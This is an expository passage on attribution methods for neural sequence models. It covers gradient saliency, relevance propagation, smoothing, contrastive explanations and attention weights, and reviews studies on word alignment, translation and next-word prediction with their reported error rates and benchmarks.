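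### A model that repeats its input

Li and colleagues published an early matrix of this kind, including the prefix, alongside their sentiment heatmaps. They used an autoencoder, a model that learns to reproduce its input. An LSTM compresses a sentence into a vector, and the model then regenerates the sentence from that vector. They trained it on 4 million English sentences with an average length of 22.5 words. The heatmaps are easy to read because every output word has an exact counterpart in the input. They scored each word by averaging the absolute values of the derivatives over the 1,000 entries of its embedding.

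The heatmaps showed these counterparts. When the next word was "hate", "movie" or "plot", the part of the input around that word had more influence on the output. Because the whole sentence has to pass through one vector, nothing in the design ties an output position to an input position, so the model must have learned the correspondence in training.

The influence of the source also faded as the output grew longer. When the model had to write "boring", the preceding output words "plot" and "is" had higher scores than the "boring" in the input. Li and colleagues concluded that the language model, which predicts each word from the words before it, gradually dominates.

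That conclusion may be too strong. "The plot is" could continue with "interesting" as easily as with "boring", so a model that reproduces the right word must have taken it from the source. The prefix words are only a step or two from the prediction, while the gradient has to pass back through the decoder and into the encoder to reach the source word. The gradient can fade even if the model keeps the information, as may have happened with "I hate the movie" in the simple recurrent network.

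### Relevance and perturbation

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to recurrent translation models with attention. LRP usually starts from a logit, but they started it from any chosen hidden state and traced that state's relevance back to the source words and the target words generated so far. This gives a separate set of scores for each stage of the computation, which they used to analyse translation errors. If a translation leaves out a source word, for example, one can check whether the word's relevance is already low in the encoder's states or drops only in the decoder.

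The drawback is that LRP then needs a rule for attention too. Ding and colleagues (a different Ding), in their 2019 paper on saliency and word alignment, doubted that LRP is mathematically sound for attention models but didn't say why. One possible reason is that attention multiplies each encoder state by a weight that also depends on the words. If LRP treats that weight like an LSTM gate and gives it no relevance, a word that mainly directs attention towards another word gets no credit.

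*A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) presents a method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It runs the model on many altered versions of the input and estimates from the resulting outputs how strongly each output token depends on each input token. These estimates form a graph linking input tokens to output tokens. The method then divides the graph into groups of closely connected tokens and returns the most relevant groups as the explanation.

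Groups are useful because many links aren't one-to-one. In English spelling, "ph" stands for a single sound that neither letter explains by itself. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested the method on spelling, treating a pronunciation dictionary as an unknown model. The method largely recovered which letters go with which sounds. The test is fair because the right answer is known, but a dictionary is much more regular than a translation model.

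### Word alignment

Translation has a large body of human judgements about which input words correspond to which output words, which sentiment classification lacks. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) defines word alignment as finding the words in a sentence that correspond to words in its translation. Several words can correspond to one, as "the day after tomorrow" does to German "übermorgen". Older translation systems depended on these links, and researchers built separate statistical programs, such as GIZA++ and fast_align, to find them.

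Neural translation models don't produce alignments as a separate step. Alignments taken from attention weights were often wrong, especially in Transformers. Ding and colleagues also pointed out that a model computes its attention weights before it chooses the next word, so they can't depend on that word. If two translations of a sentence share the same prefix and then continue with different words, the attention weights at that point are the same for both, although the two words may come from different parts of the source. The gradient is computed for a particular target word, so it can differ between the two.

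To test this, they trained recurrent (LSTM), convolutional and Transformer translation models on three language pairs. The training data contained 1.9 million sentence pairs for German and English, 1.1 million for French and English, and 0.4 million for Romanian and English. The test sets contained 508, 447 and 248 sentence pairs, respectively, in which people had marked the links between words.

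The models usually translate a sentence differently from the human translator, so the marked links wouldn't fit their output. Ding and colleagues therefore used force decoding, which makes a model process the human translation word by word, and attributed the probability of each word in that translation to the source words. They linked each output word to the source word with the highest attribution score.

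They measured the result with the alignment error rate. The human annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. If $A$ is the set of links that the method proposes, $S$ the set of sure links and $P$ the set of all links that are at least possible, the error rate is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose there are four sure links and two that are only possible. A method proposes five links, of which three are sure, one is only possible and one is wrong. Then $|A \cap S| = 3$ and $|A \cap P| = 4$, so the error rate is $1 - 7/9$, or about 22%. Of the links a method misses, only the sure ones raise the error rate.

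The table gives the error rates in percent for German to English. "Smoothed" means averaged over 30 copies of the input with random noise added, as in SmoothGrad.

| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention weights, smoothed | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Mean absolute gradient, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
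| Gradient times input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times input, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

The mean absolute gradient, the score Li and colleagues used for their autoencoder, was about as accurate as attention. Gradient times input was more accurate than attention for the convolutional model, less accurate for the LSTM and far less accurate for the Transformer. With smoothing, it was more accurate than attention for all three models, by 11 to 17 points.

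The best results are close to those of programs built for the task, even though the translation model was not trained on alignments. When Ding and colleagues combined the links from both translation directions, smoothed gradient times input on the convolutional model had error rates of 22.3% for German, 8.5% for French and 27.2% for Romanian. GIZA++ had 21.4%, 5.9% and 27.9%, while fast_align was worse on all three pairs.

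The comparison with attention is less impressive than it looks for the Transformer, because the result depends on which of the model's many sets of attention weights are used. Ding and colleagues used the average over the last layer. Li's tutorial reports that Garg and colleagues, also in 2019, averaged each layer separately on another six-layer Transformer and got an error rate of 32.6% from the fifth layer. Much of the 53.4% error rate may therefore come from a poor choice of layer. Later methods had even lower error rates because they also used the vectors that attention combines, or read the weights at a different step. By 2020 the best of them had an error rate of 17.9%, compared with 18.7% for GIZA++ in the same tutorial.

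### Sign and smoothing

Ding and colleagues attributed the absolute gradient's weakness to its lack of a sign. The method creates a false link when the largest absolute gradient in a row belongs to a source word that makes the output word less likely, as "nur" does for "should" in their German example.

The convolutional results fit this explanation, since gradient times input did better both with and without smoothing. The Transformer results fit it less well. After smoothing, the signed and unsigned scores have the same error rate for German to English, and the unsigned score is slightly better in some other tests, such as French to English (25.5% against 25.9%). In the Transformer, the sign seems to have mattered less than the smoothing.

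Without smoothing, using the sign even seems to have increased errors. If a Transformer's gradients swing between positive and negative from one point to the next, as in the sine example for SmoothGrad, the product for an important source word may be strongly negative at the point where it is computed. An irrelevant word then gets the highest score. The absolute gradient varies too, but a change of sign doesn't affect it. This probably explains why gradient times input had an error rate of 77.7% and the absolute gradient only 51.1%.

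Ding and colleagues likewise concluded that the Transformer is highly non-linear almost everywhere, so that a gradient at one point is a poor measure of a word's overall effect. In one sentence, German "wir" had a very low score for English "we" before smoothing and the highest score after it. They argued that smoothing therefore adds information from the surrounding points rather than just blurring the original scores. Averaging attention weights over the same noisy inputs raised the error for all three German-English models, so the noise alone doesn't explain the improvement.

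They tuned the noise with the Transformer on 30 sentences from the German-English test set because they had no separate tuning data, so the Transformer's 36.4% error is slightly too optimistic. The tuning can't account for much of the improvement, because those sentences are only 6% of the test set and the same settings cut the Transformer's error from 72.5% to 25.9% for French to English.

Smoothing also spread the scores over more source words. Ding and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when the scores in a row are more evenly spread. In the Transformer, entropy was 1.73 for the attention weights and 2.76 for smoothed gradient times input. The attention weights were more concentrated but more often highest on the wrong word, so a sharp heatmap is not evidence of accuracy.

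### What alignment errors measure

A low alignment error is good evidence that a translation model's predictions depend on the right source words. The scores come from the model alone, without extra training, and otherwise couldn't match human links so often. A high error is harder to interpret because Ding and colleagues list three possible causes. The model may not have learned the alignment, the attribution method may have failed to find it, or the human alignment may be ambiguous. They couldn't separate these causes and advised against using word alignment as a benchmark for attribution methods. They suggested tasks with a clearer answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

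A further problem comes from the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Human annotators link words that mean the same thing, but a good translation model also has reasons to use other words. The form of a verb may depend on its subject, and the right sense of an ambiguous word may depend on the topic. Li's tutorial describes how Ghader and Monz (2017) compared attention with human alignments for different parts of speech. Matching the human alignment correlated strongly with predicting the word well for nouns and less strongly for verbs, yet the model translated verbs more accurately than nouns on average. It presumably used more of the sentence to translate verbs. An attribution method that correctly showed this would score badly when compared with human alignments.

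With force decoding, the attributions explain words the model might never have chosen. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the models' own translations. As no one had aligned these by hand, they used the output of an automatic aligner as the reference. The error rates for smoothed gradient times input fell to 13.7% for the convolutional model, 20.5% for the LSTM and 26.6% for the Transformer. They suggest that a model's predictions are less erratic for words it chose itself, and that its translations tend to be more literal than a person's and so easier to align. Either effect could lower the error rate without the attribution method itself being more accurate.

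### One score per source word for the whole translation

In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) tested whether the scores identify words the translation depends on, without using human alignments. They computed the contribution matrix with integrated gradients, using 300 steps and zero embeddings as the source baseline. They then summed each source word's scores over all the output words and applied a softmax to the sums to get one importance value per source word.

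Completeness makes these sums easier to understand. The prefix stays fixed while the source moves away from the baseline, so the scores in row $n$ add up to

$$P(y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1},\,x) - P(y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1},\,x')$$

where $x'$ is the blank source. If the model gives "gentlemen" a probability of 0.98 with the source and 0.95 without it, the whole row adds up to only 0.03. Words that the prefix already predicts therefore contribute little to the totals, as they should. But a source word can also make one output word more likely and another less likely by the same amount, and then its total is zero even though it affects both.

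He et al. trained Transformers on 20.6 million Chinese-English, 35.5 million English-French and 1.9 million English-Japanese sentence pairs. They altered the most important words of each test sentence by deleting them, setting their embeddings to zero, or replacing them with other words of the same part of speech. They then translated the sentence again and measured how far the BLEU score fell. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

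Integrated gradients found more damaging words than the alternatives for every language pair and kind of alteration. In Chinese sentences, changing five words chosen by integrated gradients lowered the BLEU score by over 4 points more than changing five random words, and by about 1 point more than changing the five words with the highest attention weights. Choosing nouns, verbs and adjectives, or choosing words by their frequency, was only slightly better than choosing at random. The researchers also meant to compare their method with that of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but found it complicated to implement. They used attention weights instead, arguing that the two give similar scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method would have done.

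They tested word removal by blanking each source word in turn and scoring it by the change in BLEU, which requires a human translation. When only one word was altered, the word chosen this way damaged the translation more than the one chosen by integrated gradients. That result is almost guaranteed, since the method chooses the word by the same measure that the test uses. When two or more words were altered, those chosen by integrated gradients did more damage. Removing words one at a time can miss redundant words, such as "excellent" and "superb" in the earlier example, and trying every combination would take too long.

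### Finding words the translation left out

He and colleagues also tried using word importance to detect under-translation, a fault in which a neural translation model skips part of the source. A skipped word should contribute little to the output, so they looked for the source words with the lowest importance. Ten annotators, at least two per sentence, checked the Transformer's translations of 500 Chinese sentences and found 553 under-translated words in 178 of the sentences.

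The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged words that the translation left out with the share of left-out words that the method flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Lowest 5% flagged | Lowest 10% | Lowest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| Word removal | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.316 | 0.342 |

Integrated gradients was clearly the best of the three, but still not reliable. If the sentences averaged 22 words, flagging 5% of the words would mean flagging about 550, roughly as many as the translations left out. An F1 score of 0.248 would then mean that only about one in four flagged words was a real omission.

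Many false alarms probably come from words that need no translation. According to He and colleagues, 17.6% of the Chinese words had no counterpart in English, and these words had below-average importance. An attribution method cannot distinguish words that the model correctly omitted from words that it omitted by mistake.

At the other extreme, source words that corresponded to two or more output words made up 8.7% of the Chinese words but received 14.6% of the total importance. This is partly a result of the method, because the score of a word that helps produce several output words can come from several rows.

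Most surprisingly, punctuation's share of the importance in English-Japanese translation was 25% larger than its share of the words. He et al. suggested that punctuation marks divide the sentence into groups, which helps with the reordering that Japanese requires. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing only the punctuation.

### Source and prefix

These studies show how the source words share credit for a translation, but not how much the source contributes as a whole. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), whose work Li's tutorial reviews, measured this in a Transformer by perturbing the source and the prefix separately. The source mattered most when the model could copy something, such as a name, while the prefix mattered most in the middle of fixed expressions like "ladies and gentlemen".

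This helps to explain some of the errors in attention-based alignment. When the prefix dominated, attention was often highest on the full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. Ferrando and Costa-jussà suspected that the model learns to put its attention there when the source isn't useful for the prediction, because the weights have to add up to 1. For these output words, even a correct reading of the attention weights gives a meaningless link.

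Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to compare the contributions of source and prefix, and to study how the balance between them depends on the training method and the training data. LRP suits this comparison because, unlike gradient norms, it divides a fixed total among all the inputs, so one can state the relevance of the source words and of the prefix words as shares of the whole.

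A model that relies too much on its prefix may write fluent text that has little to do with the source. Dale and colleagues (2023) used scores from ALTI+ (Ferrando and colleagues, 2022) to detect such hallucinations in translation. ALTI+ tracks the contributions of source and prefix through the layers of a Transformer.

### Inseq and the student translator

As the number of methods grew, researchers needed software to compute them all in the same way. Inseq, a Python library that Sarti and colleagues released in 2023, computes attribution matrices for sequence-to-sequence models. It covers gradient methods, attention weights and methods that change the model's internal values. Some of its methods also score the words of the prefix.

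In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) used Inseq to compare eight attribution methods. They reasoned that a good explanation of one model should help another model imitate it. They computed contribution matrices for a trained "teacher" and fed them into a "student", a Transformer trained from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs. In the most successful setup, they multiplied the student's encoder attention scores by the matrix values.

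The two teachers were the small translation model Marian-MT and the much larger multilingual mBART. The students learned to reproduce either human translations or their teacher's translations. The table gives the BLEU scores for German to English.

| Matrix given to the student | Marian-MT, human translations | Marian-MT, its own translations | mBART, human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 | 26.1 |
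| Attention weights | 45.8 | 75.4 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 | 51.4 |
| Gradient times activation | 37.7 | 70.0 | 32.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 | 28.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 66.3 | 28.4 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 66.6 | 28.4 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 66.5 | 28.2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 | 24.9 |

Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how far the resulting representation changes direction. Gradient times activation applies gradient times input to the encoder's last layer instead of the embeddings. Gradient SHAP averages gradients over noisy inputs, random baselines and random points between them. The ranking was similar for French and Arabic, with attention weights and value zeroing in the top two places and Gradient SHAP last.

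Each student also received a matrix during the test, and computing that matrix requires the translation the student is supposed to produce, so the high BLEU scores don't mean that the students translated well. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and use the scores only to compare methods. But it also affects the comparison, because a matrix can help the student by revealing something about the answer, such as its word order, even if it doesn't reflect how the teacher worked. Random and roughly diagonal matrices both lowered the scores, so a matrix has to contain real information to help, but the experiment can't show that the most informative matrix is also the most faithful one.

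The large gains came from using the matrices in the encoder's attention, which adds to this doubt. That attention links source words only to each other, while the matrices link source words to output words. The attention between encoder and decoder is the more natural place for them, but they rarely helped there and often did harm. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the encoder lets the whole network use information about words still to come.

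The comparison also put the gradient methods at a disadvantage. The researchers reduced each vector of gradient-based scores to its L2 norm, which removes the sign from gradient times input and breaks the completeness of integrated gradients. Unsurprisingly, gradient times input and the gradient norm gave almost the same result. The eight methods also didn't include SmoothGrad, which made the largest difference for Transformers in the alignment tests of Ding and colleagues. The researchers tried averaging the entries of each vector instead, but the norm always worked better for the students.

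To explain the ranking, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another Transformer to predict each method's matrices from the source sentence and its translation. The more often it identified the three highest-scoring source words for each output word, the more that method's matrices had helped the students, with a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97 across the eight methods. The students may therefore have gained most from the matrices that are easiest for a Transformer to reproduce. Attention weights have an advantage on that measure because they come from a Transformer's own attention.

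## Attributing next-word predictions in language models

A language model predicts each next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. An attribution method can use the predicted token's logit as its target score, but the resulting word scores often do little to explain why the model predicted that token rather than another.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates the problem with the text "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word rules out verbs that don't end in "-ing", but it allows "crying" and "walking" as well as "barking". The prediction combines several choices, including the part of speech, the form of the verb, and whether the action suits a dog. The gradient of a single logit mixes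 the evidence for all of these choices, and the evidence about grammar can obscure the rest.

### Why this token and not that one

Yin and Neubig therefore asked why the model predicted a token $y$ instead of a chosen alternative $f$, called the foil. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had already produced such explanations for text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. For language models, Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods by replacing the logit $s_y$ with the difference $s_y - s_f$. The contrastive gradient norm is the L1 norm of its gradient:

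$$\phi(t) = \left\| \nabla_t (s_y - s_f) \right\|_1$$

Contrastive gradient times input is $\nabla_t (s_y - s_f)\cdot e_t$. Contrastive erasure sets a word's embedding to zero and measures how much the difference between the two logits falls:

$$\phi(t) = \big[s_y(e) - s_f(e)\big] - \big[s_y(e_{\setminus t}) - s_f(e_{\setminus t})\big]$$

Here $e_{\setminus t}$ is the input with word $t$ zeroed.

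The subtraction helps because each logit is a dot product $w_y \cdot h$ between the token's output vector and the model's final hidden state. The difference is $(w_y - w_f)\cdot h$, so any component the two output vectors share, such as one that favours "-ing" verbs, cancels out. Log-probabilities give the same result as logits because the softmax denominator also cancels.

The table uses invented numbers for gradient times input to show the effect on the example sentence.

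| Word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking", not "crying" | "barking", not "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| dog | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| from | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

"From" has the highest score for each of "barking", "crying" and "walking", so it almost cancels out in the comparisons. "Dog" explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking". Yin and Neubig found the same pattern in GPT-2.

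For gradient times input and erasure, the contrastive score is the target's score minus the foil's, but this isn't true of the gradient norm. If a word's gradient is $(3, 1)$ for the target and $(3, -1)$ for the foil, both L1 norms are 4, so their difference is 0, but the contrastive gradient is $(0, 2)$, with a norm of 2. Swapping the target and the foil also leaves the norm unchanged, so it doesn't distinguish a word that raises the target and lowers the foil from one that does the opposite, although Yin and Neubig describe it as measuring the first effect.

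Foils also help with translation models, where the choice between two words may depend on the translation so far. One model translated "it" as the masculine "il" in a French sentence about a vase. Without a foil, the English word "vase" received a high score. With the feminine "elle" as the foil, so did the French words "nouveau vase", which carry the gender.

### Agreement with grammar

To test the method on a larger scale, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, replacing "herself" with "himself" breaks the agreement with "Katherine". They wrote rules to find the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, then checked how highly each attribution method ranked it. They used two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion).

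The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for GPT-2 on four kinds of sentence. A sentence scores 1 if the deciding word ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. Each pair of numbers gives the plain method's result first and the contrastive method's second.

| Example | Average distance to deciding word | Random scores | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
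| Katherine can't help **herself** | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.48, 0.81 | 0.47, 0.79 | 0.76, 0.96 |
| A sketch of lights **doesn't** appear | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.58, 0.62 | 0.37, 0.63 | 0.43, 0.50 |
| Tracy praises those lucky **guys** | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.35, 0.48 | 0.58, 0.68 |
| Phillip was lifting this **mouse** | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.98, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.35 |

The contrastive versions do better in the first three rows and much worse in the last, where the deciding word comes directly before the prediction. Plain gradient times input tends to highlight the previous word regardless of the question, so its near-perfect 0.98 there is probably luck. The contrastive methods should still have highlighted "this". Either they failed or GPT-2 relied on something else, and the test doesn't show which.

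On average, the contrastive versions agreed better with the grammatical evidence in both models, and the advantage mostly grew with the distance to the deciding word. Results for individual methods were less consistent. Contrast improved the reciprocal rank for erasure on 9 of the 11 sentence types listed in both models, but for gradient times input it did so on 7 types in GPT-2 and only 3 in GPT-Neo. The test measures agreement with the words that ought to matter, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

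### Predicting the model's choice

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations help people predict what GPT-2 will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two candidate next words, and guessed which one the model preferred. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of 10 word pairs, giving 4,000 answers. Half of the study's 20 word pairs came from BLiMP, and the rest were pairs that GPT-2 often confuses, such as "summer" and "winter". The model was right in exactly half the examples, so students couldn't succeed by always choosing the correct word.

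| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrast improved the guesses by about 1.5 percentage points, a borderline result (p = 0.050). When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did little better than chance with any explanation. The clearest difference was in how useful the students found erasure, but people can find an explanation useful without making better predictions from it.

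### Grouping foils by their explanations

If two foils need the same evidence to rule them out, their contrastive explanations should be similar. Yin and Neubig used this idea to look for general patterns in GPT-2. They took the 10 most frequent words of each major part of speech as targets and 10,000 vocabulary items as foils. For each pair, they computed the scores in 500 sentences from Wikipedia articles and joined them into one long vector. They then grouped foils with similar vectors.

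Some groups matched grammatical categories. For the target "page", a singular noun, one group consisted of plurals such as "tabs" and "icons". For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". The closest words to "she" in the embedding table, however, included "he" and "they", so the groups reflect more than similarity between embeddings. Other groups are harder to interpret, such as one for "five" that mixes "the", "to", "not" and "1". Yin and Neubig judged the groups by inspection, so it's unclear how typical the good examples are.

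The word scores within a group can suggest what the model relies on. GPT-2 used "relativity" to choose "black" over other colours, presumably because the text was about black holes. When it chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, a gender-neutral name or a name of the opposite gender had often influenced the choice.

Yin and Neubig left erasure out of this experiment because it takes too much computation. With this many foils, though, erasure should take less computation than the gradient methods. Running the model once without a word gives the logits of all 10,000 foils, while the gradient methods need a backward pass for each one.

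### Finding a foil in practice

BLiMP supplies a foil with each sentence, but in ordinary text researchers have to choose one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the mistakes of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. They looked for the first wrong token in each answer and a replacement that would lead the model to a correct answer. They also required the model to prefer the wrong token by more than 1 logit. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the test, produced a suitable pair.

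Tan and colleagues then attributed the logit difference to the input with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). One prompt forbade commas, but the smallest model wrote one where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, although it did in a larger model that followed the instruction. In three of the four tests, the word scores alone revealed a similar pattern in most of the suitable cases. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained, since a wrong digit may come from the model's faulty calculation rather than from a neglected word.

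The logit difference is also a common target in research on a model's internal components. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), for example, uses it to score input tokens by the paths connecting them to the output.

### Jacobian Scopes

A contrastive explanation requires two tokens, and even the plain gradient requires one. But a translator may have several good ways to continue a sentence, and explaining one of them may leave out what matters for the others. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, extend the gradient norm to properties of the whole prediction. Let $h$ be the final hidden state, and let the Jacobian $J_t = \partial h / \partial e_t$ hold the derivatives of all its entries with respect to a word's embedding. For a chosen direction $v$, the score is

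$$\phi(t) = \left\| v^{\mathsf T} J_t \right\|_2$$

Like the plain L2 gradient norm, this needs only one backward pass, but it measures sensitivity along $v$ instead of the sensitivity of one logit. Liu and colleagues propose three directions:

- Semantic Scope uses the target token's output vector $w_y$. It is the L2 gradient norm of the target's logit under another name.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $h$ alters the predicted probabilities most. This direction is the leading eigenvector of $W^{\mathsf T}(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T})W$, where $p$ holds the probabilities and the rows of $W$ are the output vectors.
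- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $h$ itself and so measures sensitivity of the length of $h$. If $h$ grows longer without turning, all the logits grow in proportion and the model becomes more confident.

The contrastive gradient norm fits the same formula with $v = w_y - w_f$, except that it uses L1 instead of L2. If only two tokens have non-negligible probability, Fisher Scope's matrix reduces to $p_1 p_2 (w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^{\mathsf T}$, whose leading eigenvector points along $w_1 - w_2$. Fisher Scope then ranks the words in the same order as an L2 contrastive norm with the second most likely token as the foil.

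Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, in which predicting the last word requires the wider context, and 1,000 German texts with English translations. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and combined the resulting changes in the log-probability of the correct token into one number, where lower is better.

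| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −1.55 | −1.78 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.81 | −1.20 |

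The best Scope significantly outperformed the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on translation with the larger Gemma model. When Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with padding instead of zeros, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12.

Most of the gains are small compared with the gap between any of the methods and random scores. The researchers also picked the best of three Scopes on the same passages they used for the significance tests, which favours their methods. The comparison omits contrastive methods and the signed versions of gradient times input and integrated gradients.

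Fisher and Temperature Scope do well even though neither is given the correct token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the words that affect the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. If so, a method can do well on this test without explaining why the model chose one token over another. For example, removing "from" would probably make "barking" much less likely, but "from" doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying".

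In these models, integrated gradients give early words high scores regardless of their meaning. Near the all-zero baseline, the model's attention concentrates on the first few positions, and the gradients there are large enough to dominate the average. The Scopes avoid this part of the path, but like the plain gradient norm, they are local and have no sign.

### NormXLogit

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) do without the backward pass in *NormXLogit*. A classifier normally applies its output layer to one position, such as the special first token in BERT. NormXLogit applies that layer to the final vector $h_t$ at every position, and multiplies the logit of the predicted class $k$ by the length of the word's input embedding:

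$$\phi(t) = \left\| e_t \right\|_2 \, s_k(h_t)$$

The logit is meant to show how strongly each position supports the prediction. Rare, informative words tend to have longer embeddings, so the embedding's length gives them more weight. The score has a sign, and one forward pass computes it for every class.

Abbasi and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, DeBERTa and BERT. They removed between 10% and 90% of the words, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. They also tested keeping only the highest-scoring words, where a smaller fall is better. DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through the layers, was available only for BERT.

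| Method | LLaMA 2, film reviews, removed | BERT, film reviews, removed | BERT, sentence pairs, removed | BERT, sentence pairs, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.362 |
| Gradient norm | 0.216 | 0.331 | 0.460 | 0.250 |
| Gradient times input | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.456 | 0.245 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.221 |
| DecompX | – | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.157 |
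| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.381 |

NormXLogit beat the gradient methods in most of the removal tests, but it did not beat DecompX on BERT's classification tasks. It often did worse when the model saw only the chosen words, and in the last column it was worse than random. Abbasi and colleagues explain that it picks words that matter in context but can't support the prediction alone. They reduced all the gradient scores with the L1 norm, so these comparisons again leave out the signed versions. On the film reviews, even embedding length alone, which ignores everything LLaMA 2 does with the words, scored 0.299 and beat every gradient method.

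The method is fast, taking 0.36 seconds for a 512-token input to BERT, compared with 0.78 for the gradient norm and 1.79 for integrated gradients. But it does not measure whether the prediction depends on a word. LLaMA 2 processes text from left to right, and the classifier uses the last position. The logit at an earlier position is therefore roughly the classifier's prediction for the text up to that point, not the contribution of one word.

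A second experiment used BLiMP with RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words. In almost all layers, NormXLogit matched the grammatical evidence better than three methods that track how information mixes between positions. The match improved further when Abbasi and colleagues replaced the correct word's logit with that of "plural". Since RoBERTa didn't have to predict "plural", this suggests that the score partly measures what a position's vector resembles. They didn't test the method on next-word prediction, where it would have the same problem as in LLaMA 2. At the position of "dog", the logit of "barking" measures how well "barking" would follow "Can you stop the dog", rather than how much "dog" contributes to the prediction after "from".

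## Gradient scores compared with attention weights

Attention weights look like an input attribution, since the forward pass already computes one for each position. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, and encouraged this reading by describing a weight as the probability that an output word is a translation of a given source word. They also plotted the weights to see which source positions mattered most. Others made similar plots for text classifiers, and from 2019 researchers argued over whether such plots explain anything.

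### What an attention weight leaves out

Most models in the dispute were bidirectional LSTM classifiers with a single attention layer. If $h_i$ is the LSTM's state at position $i$, $\alpha_i$ its attention weight and $w$ the output weights of a class, the logit (without its constant) is

$$s = w\cdot\sum_i \alpha_i h_i = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w\cdot h_i)$$

Position $i$ therefore contributes $\alpha_i (w \cdot h_i)$, so the attention weight is only one of two factors. Suppose a classifier gives "film" an attention weight of 0.6 and "dull" 0.3, and $w \cdot h_i$ for the negative class is 0.1 at "film" and 2 at "dull". "Film" then contributes 0.06 and "dull" 0.6, although "film" has twice the attention weight. The attention weight is also never negative, so it can't show whether a position counts for or against the class.

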